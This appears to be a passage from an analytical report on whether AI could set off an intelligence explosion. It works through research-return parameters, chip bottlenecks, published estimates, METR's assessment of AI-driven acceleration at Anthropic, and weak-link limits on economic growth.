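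Suppose efficiency doubles in the first six months after AI takes over the research, and λ is 0.6. The outcome then depends on β.

| β | *r* | The tenth doubling takes | The first ten doublings take | An endless series would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 15 months | 8.3 years | For ever |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 0.2 | 3 | 15 days | 23 months | 25 months |

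Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. If *r* is 3, they take less than two years, which is the kind of explosion that Kokotajlo and Christiano worry about. If *r* is 1.2, the loop accelerates, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the one before. The second doubling would take 5.6 months, compared with 6.7 months if *r* were 0.8, and nobody could reliably distinguish the two with today's measurements.

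An *r* below 1 is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump, but progress could still be unusually fast. If AI took over research in 2028 and *r* were 0.8, software would still become a thousand times as efficient by 2036. That wouldn't make AI a thousand times as capable, but there would be ten more years of progress before 2046.

### What stops the series before infinity

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a version of this loop with no diminishing returns. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Discussing this model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The formula may still be accurate for many doublings before speed reaches physical limits.

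Ord adds a limit that is missing from most models. The formula treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. But a company has to design and train a new model before that model can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and he proves that if it never falls below some minimum, efficiency cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each new model.

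This rules out infinite growth but not an explosion in the ordinary sense. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least a month. With *r* at 3, the loop would reach that minimum at the eighth doubling. Efficiency would then double every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until it ran into some other limit. Ord thinks a sequence like this is plausible, with growth speeding up as AI shortens each round, continuing at a fast but steady rate, and then levelling off.

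AI might also speed up only some parts of AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to produce "growth spurts", which end when the remaining parts become the bottleneck. AI will probably improve fastest the parts where people can easily check the result, such as making an existing model run faster. New model designs are harder to test. Some of the easy parts are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

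For these reasons, a measurement of *r* today is only a guide to the next few doublings. Ord makes the point more strongly: without assuming a particular formula, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks like the start of a run to infinity, but a quantity that continued in this way would be finite at every date. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but the case with *r* = 3 in the table has a value of 1.4 on his definition.)

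### Chips for experiments

The model so far includes only the thinking part of research. AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and they would all compete for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* accounts for this by modelling research with two inputs, labour that grows in proportion to software efficiency and a constant amount of computing power for experiments.

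The effect of the constant input depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Let *L* be labour and *C* be computing power for experiments, each set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight and σ is 0.5, research output is 1/(0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*). If *C* stays at 1, ten times as much labour raises output from 1 to 1.8, and even unlimited AI researchers can at most double it, because the 0.5/*C* term does not shrink. With λ at 0.6, efficiency would then grow at most 1.5 times as fast.

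Other values of σ lead to very different results, again with equal weights and a fixed stock of chips.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

A shortage of chips weakens the loop even where there is no upper limit. When σ is 1, doubling labour raises research output by only 41%, so the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2. With *r* = 1.2, it would therefore slow down. With *r* = 3, it would still accelerate, but if the first doubling again took six months, the endless series of doublings would take 7.5 years instead of 25 months.

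Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and how companies respond should show how well one can replace the other. They will buy far more computing power per researcher if the two are good substitutes, but keep the ratio about the same if research needs them in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the estimates as ranging from 0 (fixed proportions) to above 1 (substitutes). That range is compatible with everything in the table above.

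Whether computing power and researchers appear to substitute for each other depends on how one counts computing power. Companies' stocks of chips have grown faster than their staff, which looks like substitution if one counts operations. But the leading models have grown as well, so a test on a model of that size now takes much more computing power. If computing power per researcher and the computing power needed for a useful test both rise tenfold, each researcher still runs the same number of tests. If one counts tests instead of operations, the same purchases look like fixed proportions of computing power and researchers.

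Which count is right depends on whether small tests reliably predict results at large scale. If a method that works on a small model nearly always works on a large one, researchers can keep their tests small, and better software will let them run those tests with even less computing power. If only tests near the largest scale are informative, the shortage of chips will be severe. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

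### What the estimates of *r* measure

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, *r*, is simple to estimate when efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. The extra research effort must then have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input.

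Forethought concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI have also made several estimates, including one by Erdil and two colleagues based on computer chess. Tadepalli compares most of the figures below, but the one from Cunningham and colleagues comes from their own paper.

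| Estimate | Basis | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Efficiency gains by field, against growth in inputs | None given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, later in 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
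| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Training language models | About 1 | None given |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which slightly favours acceleration, but all except two of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also share some data and methods, so the seven rows are much weaker evidence than seven independent measurements.

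Researchers disagree first about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives an *r* of 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year when all stages of training are counted. If effort still triples each year, these imply an *r* between about 0.4 and 2.1. The growth in effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than earlier figures suggest.

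Nearly all the evidence comes from years when companies were also adding chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better algorithms had multiplied efficiency by about 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 a year for small ones. This fits Erdil's argument that many improvements help only a company that keeps adding chips.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation of the same finding. Researchers knew that more chips were coming, so they looked for methods that would work well on more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods suited to the chips they had. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but they have opposite implications for a software-only explosion.

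Past estimates also reflect how well human researchers work together. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel do worse than models of an explosion assume. They finish many problems sooner, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. If extra duplication cut λ from 0.6 to 0.3, *r* would fall by half, so the case with *r* = 1.2 would have *r* = 0.6 instead. Naam acknowledges that there is little experimental data. A company could also avoid adding duplication by using more efficient software to run the same number of agents faster, though the agents would still have to wait for experiments.

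### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of AI research, so the loop could be weak today even if *r* is well above 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much a better model would have to help for AI progress to accelerate without any more people or chips. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many tests. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

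The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%.

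These are averages over more than a year, and the latest points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They published before METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic.

Naam is more sceptical. He expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same thing by strength as Cunningham and colleagues, each ECI point has been adding only 1.5–3% to research effort. The 16 points would then have multiplied effort by about 1.3 to 1.6. An increase that small is possible even if staff are right about their own productivity, because they may save time on tasks that were not holding the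 research up.

His estimate and theirs both imply that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they differ greatly on how far short it fell. If each point has to add 15% and now adds 9%, a moderate improvement in AI's usefulness would be enough. If each point now adds 2%, AI's usefulness to researchers would have to rise far more with each point. Full automation could cause such a change by removing the human steps that slow everything else, so an average from the years of partial automation is a poor guide to what would follow.

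According to Noahpinion's summary of work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Each step on the ECI does take more resources than the last, but this does not settle whether *r* is above 1. The index is roughly logarithmic, so each equal step requires multiplying efficiency or computing power by the same factor. The resources needed for a step can therefore rise every year even when *r* is 3. If ideas are getting harder to find, then β is above zero, as it is in all three worked cases, but the sceptical conclusion requires β to be larger than λ.

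### Better researchers and more of them

Jones's formula adds up research effort without accounting for differences in researchers' ability. Tadepalli objects that, in such a model, enough first-year computer-science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of AI work that each chip supports on those tasks.

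An intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and capability to rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company gets plenty of AI work on some tasks but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

Tadepalli calculates one return for efficiency and one for capability, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur in his model. The return for efficiency is 1.07, so a fall of 6% would prevent an explosion. The return for capability is 3.45. When he drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support a probability estimate.

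The return for capability depends on METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli's other central figures imply that the horizon on research tasks needs to double only about every 15 months for AI research to keep speeding itself up. METR's horizons have grown much faster than that. The horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks may be growing too slowly, since Naam reports that OpenAI's AI completed tasks of about 15 minutes unaided 80% of the time, both in July and over the first seven months of the year. Staff may have given better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

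Tadepalli leaves computing power for experiments out of the model, so the 49% figure is too high if chips are a serious bottleneck. He also treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency, and never lets AI automate research completely, which could make the figure too low. The AI Futures Project's forecasts rely heavily on AI having that skill.

### When the stock of chips grows too

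A software-only explosion is the hardest kind to sustain, because AI research would have to keep speeding itself up without more computing power. But AI companies are buying chips as fast as they can, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's computing capacity for AI doubles about every seven months.

More chips can keep a weak loop going. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% longer than the last. If the stock grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) times that of the stock, which here is four times. A stock that doubled every two years would therefore keep software efficiency doubling every six months. This assumes that experiments are not a bottleneck, but new chips would ease that bottleneck too.

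The growth in chips could come to depend on AI, as in the economy-wide loop that Erdil expects. Forethought thinks a loop in software alone and one that also includes chip design are each more likely than not to accelerate. If AI takes over chip production too, it considers acceleration very likely eventually.

### Experiments that would narrow the range

Tadepalli finds that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth produce one. AI companies could narrow the range of plausible rates by publishing how much computing power their models since 2024 have needed to reach a given score. They would also have to publish how much they spent on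 researchers, experiments and AI agents, since *r* depends on effort too.

To measure the shortage of chips, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power. The differences in what teams receive would have to be large. Doubling a team's labour raises its output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a gap that ordinary variation between teams could easily hide. Cutting its computing power to a tenth would be far more informative. With equal weights, output would fall to 18% of its former level if σ is 0.5, 32% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2. Companies could make the experiment cheaper by replacing some of the people with AI agents. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both, though the answers would be guesses.

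A randomised trial could also test the 15% threshold. A company could give some teams its newest model and others a model five ECI points behind, then compare how much useful research they did. Under Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the loop would sustain itself only if having the newer model were equivalent to slightly more than doubling research effort. At 9% a point, it would be equivalent to multiplying effort by only about 1.5. The trial would have to count improvements that held up when tested on large models, because lines of code and hours saved can rise without making the next model any better.

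Ord also wants companies to report their generation times, including the time to train a new model from scratch. If those times stopped falling even as AI did more of the research, an intelligence explosion would be running into a limit that more AI researchers had not removed.

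## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR ran the best experiment on this question in 2025 and found that AI made good programmers slower. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The models had become far better in between, which explains much of the change. But METR had also switched from measuring how long a programmer takes to finish a task to measuring how fast a company's models improve.

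### The 2025 trial and what followed

METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and modify). They completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that when AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut it by almost 40%.

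A job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developer thought it had taken 80. The slowdown was measured among developers working on code they already knew very well, and it is weak evidence about today's tools. Their misjudgment matters more now, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

In February 2026 METR announced that it was redesigning its second study because AI use had become so common that it affected which people and tasks ended up in the sample. The trial requires people to do some of their work without AI. If those who gain most from AI refuse to take part, or withhold tasks they would hate to do by hand, the measured benefit will be too small. Blockchain.News' *METR and EpochAI Set Transparent Benchmarking Standard for Developer Productivity with AI* (2026) reports METR's view at the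 time that the slowdown finding was out of date and that there were signs of a speed-up, but that the new data were unreliable.

In May, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was this large. If these workers overestimated as much as the developers had in 2025, the true range would be about 0.9 to 1.3. The error need not be the same with much better tools, but the calculation shows that a self-reported gain of 1.4 is weak evidence of a real gain.

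In November METR piloted an experiment that avoids the recruitment problem by giving everyone an AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. This measures how much more a newer model helps than an older one, which a feedback loop in AI research depends on. However, one script is a narrow sample of research, and its running time is unusually easy to measure.

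### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, but it accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures only the quantity of code.

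Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code, if each line were as useful as before, would mean AI coding tools alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieves. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

A simple example shows why an eightfold increase in code raises research output by much less than eight times. Suppose coding takes up a third of a researcher's time, as it did before, and can partly substitute for the rest of the job (an elasticity of 1). Research output then rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If half of the code is now padding, so that useful code has only quadrupled, the factor is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The company's overall progress would rise by even less, since experiments still have to wait for chips.

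Anthropic's surveys have produced larger numbers, with staff reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, on one natural reading, this means the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post considers a gain that large very unlikely.

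In May, METR (2026) also criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it. METR, which later found the acceleration inside Anthropic, was therefore not inclined to accept the company's figures without question.

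In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. One reason for caution is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Another is that the index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. If the 26% refers to working time and Claude did all of it instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, and research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from Claude helping with the work that people still lead.

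OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that, among the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully, more than half needed human intervention. A system that needs help that often can still save time, but it isn't yet running a research programme. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

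Until November, the most direct estimates of the pace of progress were in Anthropic's system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks. According to Zvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Cunningham, Rush, Whitfill and Wijk published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Cunningham and Whitfill had also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which left open whether AI could soon sustain its own acceleration. Zvi says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up.

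METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, records of improvements in the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, counts of code and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say when they depended on something it could not show. Zvi quotes METR as saying that it submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

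METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025 to October 2026, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR describes this in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as roughly the same progress in one year as in the previous two.

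The estimate depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic describes Model 2 as only "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it includes data from the newer models. Zvi points out that, based on released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before.

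**Computing power.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing, because steady growth, such as fivefold every year, adds about as much to progress in one year as in the next. Only a change in the growth rate would make progress speed up. METR used Anthropic's own figures to compare growth before and after October 2025, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison. METR's statement covers only training, and a company can spend more on experiments or on running AI agents while training compute grows at its old rate. Spending more on agents is part of having AI do the research, but more experiments would help human researchers too.

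METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae reports that it considers this number very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, which would raise the pace to roughly 1.7 without the other causes. METR's wider range for the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3, and the same share would imply a pace of about 1.2 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the faster period began.

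The 80% is a judgement, since there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. METR reasons partly by elimination. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising in a field with diminishing returns unless some input had grown remarkably fast. The use of AI had grown that fast, while training compute had not. This is reasonable, but it would also attribute to AI the effect of anything METR missed, such as a very good idea from a human researcher.

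In informal Slack polls in October, staff using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

METR suggested another reason in an earlier note on what it calls task substitution. It distinguished the time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had AI from the time it saves on the tasks they do now. An engineer might spend an hour using AI to make ten charts that would have taken her twelve hours by hand. She made them twelve times as fast, but without AI she would have made only one, and the other nine may be worth very little.

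Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant and much less by doing research on its own, although there were signs that independent work would soon matter more. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

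### How far to trust the estimate

METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

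The concern about checkable tasks is probably the most serious. In March, METR found that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a well-known programming benchmark. If Anthropic now makes twice as much progress on tests, its progress on work that satisfies a demanding colleague may have risen by a larger or smaller factor. METR limits its claim to "well-specified tasks" for this reason.

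Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets itself. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

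McCandlish's reason for the redactions is plausible, but Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and signs that a company is pulling ahead appeal to investors. METR takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its researchers' independence is good evidence that they reported what they saw, but it doesn't show that they interpreted it correctly. They disagreed among themselves about the interpretation.

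Public data look much steadier. Epoch AI found that the best score by any company on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024 but has hardly sped up since. Epoch's September 2026 figures show an average rise of 14 points a year over the previous two years, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace of the whole field since October 2025, the index should be rising by nearly 30 points a year.

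The two findings can both be true. Anthropic's best models were unreleased, so they had no effect on the public index. Anthropic could also have sped up while other companies did not, and a company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while without advancing the frontier. If Anthropic keeps up its new pace and its models lead the field, the public index should climb well above its trend once those models are released. If the index keeps rising by around 15 points a year through 2027, METR's estimate was too high or the acceleration did not last.

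The 2024 acceleration also shows that faster progress needn't come from AI doing research. It coincided with reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it checked, and all three concentrated on programming and mathematics. It found none in the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. That may be because companies had not trained their models for that setting, although Epoch had too little early data to be sure.

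Revenue is another public measure, but it can mislead about whether AI research is speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic made up more of the total. Overall research progress could speed up in the same way if the fastest company came to dominate the field.

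Doubters also cite Naam's finding that OpenAI's AI could reliably complete research tasks of only about 15 minutes without help. This is good evidence that AI was not close to running OpenAI's research by itself last summer. It is weaker evidence against METR's result, because Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from AI working alongside people. An assistant that completes a hundred 15-minute tasks a day can save a researcher a lot of time even if it can't work alone for an afternoon.

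### A single speed-up or a compounding one

The acceleration of 2024 was a one-time gain. A new kind of training raised the pace of progress, and the public index has since risen steadily at the higher rate. AI assistance could also produce a one-time gain. If researchers spend half their time programming and AI makes programming instant, they will work twice as fast, but an even better programming model can't speed them up further.

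The speed-up will compound only if each better model makes research faster than the last model did. AI would have to take on more of the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. The table shows three ways the next few years could go after a first year at double the old pace. Each entry is that year's progress, measured in years at the old pace.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
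|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Each increase half the last | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.9 | 16 |
| Pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 62 |

METR's estimate covers only the first column, so it is compatible with all three rows. Its successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 cover overlapping periods, and each adds a few newer models, so the rise does not establish that the speedup is compounding. The newer models scored above the earlier trend, which could mean that the pace is still rising, but with an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, it could also be chance.

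The rapid growth in the share of research that Claude leads is better evidence for compounding, since it suggests that AI is moving beyond programming. However, METR still listed limited judgement among the models' weaknesses in an update on 20 November, and judgement is a large part of the remaining work. A second year of data should help, since METR could probably tell a pace of 2 from a pace of 4, although its measurements are so imprecise that it could hardly tell 2 from 3.

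In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. They were forecasting growth in effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, so METR's figures for Anthropic don't settle whether that speedup has happened. But the top of METR's range for Anthropic is now a threefold pace, more than two years before the forecast's deadline.

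Even a one-time speed-up would matter for a twenty-year forecast. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task. If they assumed research would continue at its old pace, and the whole field now moved twice as fast, the sixteen years left at the end of 2026 would shrink to eight, moving the date to about 2034. Some respondents had presumably allowed for a speed-up already, and METR found the doubling in only one company and on tasks that are easy to specify. Those are reasonable grounds for rejecting the 2034 date, but doubters can no longer cite the 2025 trial as evidence that AI doesn't help.

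## How far the economy would be held back by what machines cannot do

A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American output per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes this comparison from Charles Jones, the economist whose model of research was described earlier. Jones attributes the steady growth to *weak links*, tasks that nobody has automated and that limit the output of everything depending on them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. AGI could likewise make cognitive work almost free while the supply of builders, nurses and lorries still limited output.

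### The weak-link calculation

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measured how well extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. It also measures how well plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose σ is 0.5, and tasks that account for a share *s* of spending become *x* times as productive while everything else stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

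1 / (*s*/*x* + 1 − *s*)

As *x* grows without limit, *s*/*x* approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer.

| Share of the economy with unlimited productivity | Workers and equipment stay where they are | Freed workers and equipment move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
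| One-third | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 2 | 4 |
| Nine-tenths | 10 | 100 |

The middle column uses the formula from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The last column follows *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) in assuming that the freed workers and equipment move to the work machines cannot do. If machines take over nine-tenths of the work, ten times as many people can do the remaining tenth, which multiplies the gain in the middle column by ten.

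The true figure probably lies between the columns, since an accountant would need time to become an electrician. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, bottlenecks are likewise weaker when workers move freely than when they move slowly. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work that AI might take over at a third of GDP. If it became unlimited, output would rise by half. If all the people who had done it then took physical jobs, doubling the labour there, but the stock of buildings and machines did not grow, output would instead double. Spread over twenty years, these gains would add only 2 to 3.5 percentage points a year to growth.

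The same gains could meet this report's marker of disruption if they arrived within a few years. That marker, growth of 10% a year for three years, raises output by 33%. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would raise it by about 9%, so a one-off gain of 22% would supply the rest. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, making 18% of the world economy unlimited within three years would be enough. Weak links limit the total gain, but they do not determine how quickly it arrives.

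The ceiling is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only about a fifth. At 0.75 output would more than triple, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but that is for substitution between machines and workers in the American economy, not between individual tasks. All such estimates come from economies in which people did nearly all the thinking, so they may not hold once machines do it.

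### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when it was written. Musicians' pay still has to rise with pay elsewhere, or they will find other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, as do nursing and teaching, an effect known as *Baumol's cost disease*. As the products of the fastest-improving sectors get cheaper, those sectors shrink as a share of spending, while the slower ones take up more of it and slow the growth of the whole economy.

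If half the economy improves by 10% a year, the other half doesn't improve at all, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, total growth starts at 5%. After twenty years, the improving half has become so cheap that it accounts for only 13% of spending, and total growth has fallen to 1.3%, even though the machines are still improving by 10% a year.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, firms can automate more tasks every year while growth stays steady, because each automated task becomes cheap and makes up a smaller share of the economy. Under some conditions, automating research alone can make growth explode. Growth can also explode if machines take over every task in producing both goods and ideas, because no slow sector then remains to limit it. Even a few tasks that machines cannot do can therefore hold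 growth back.

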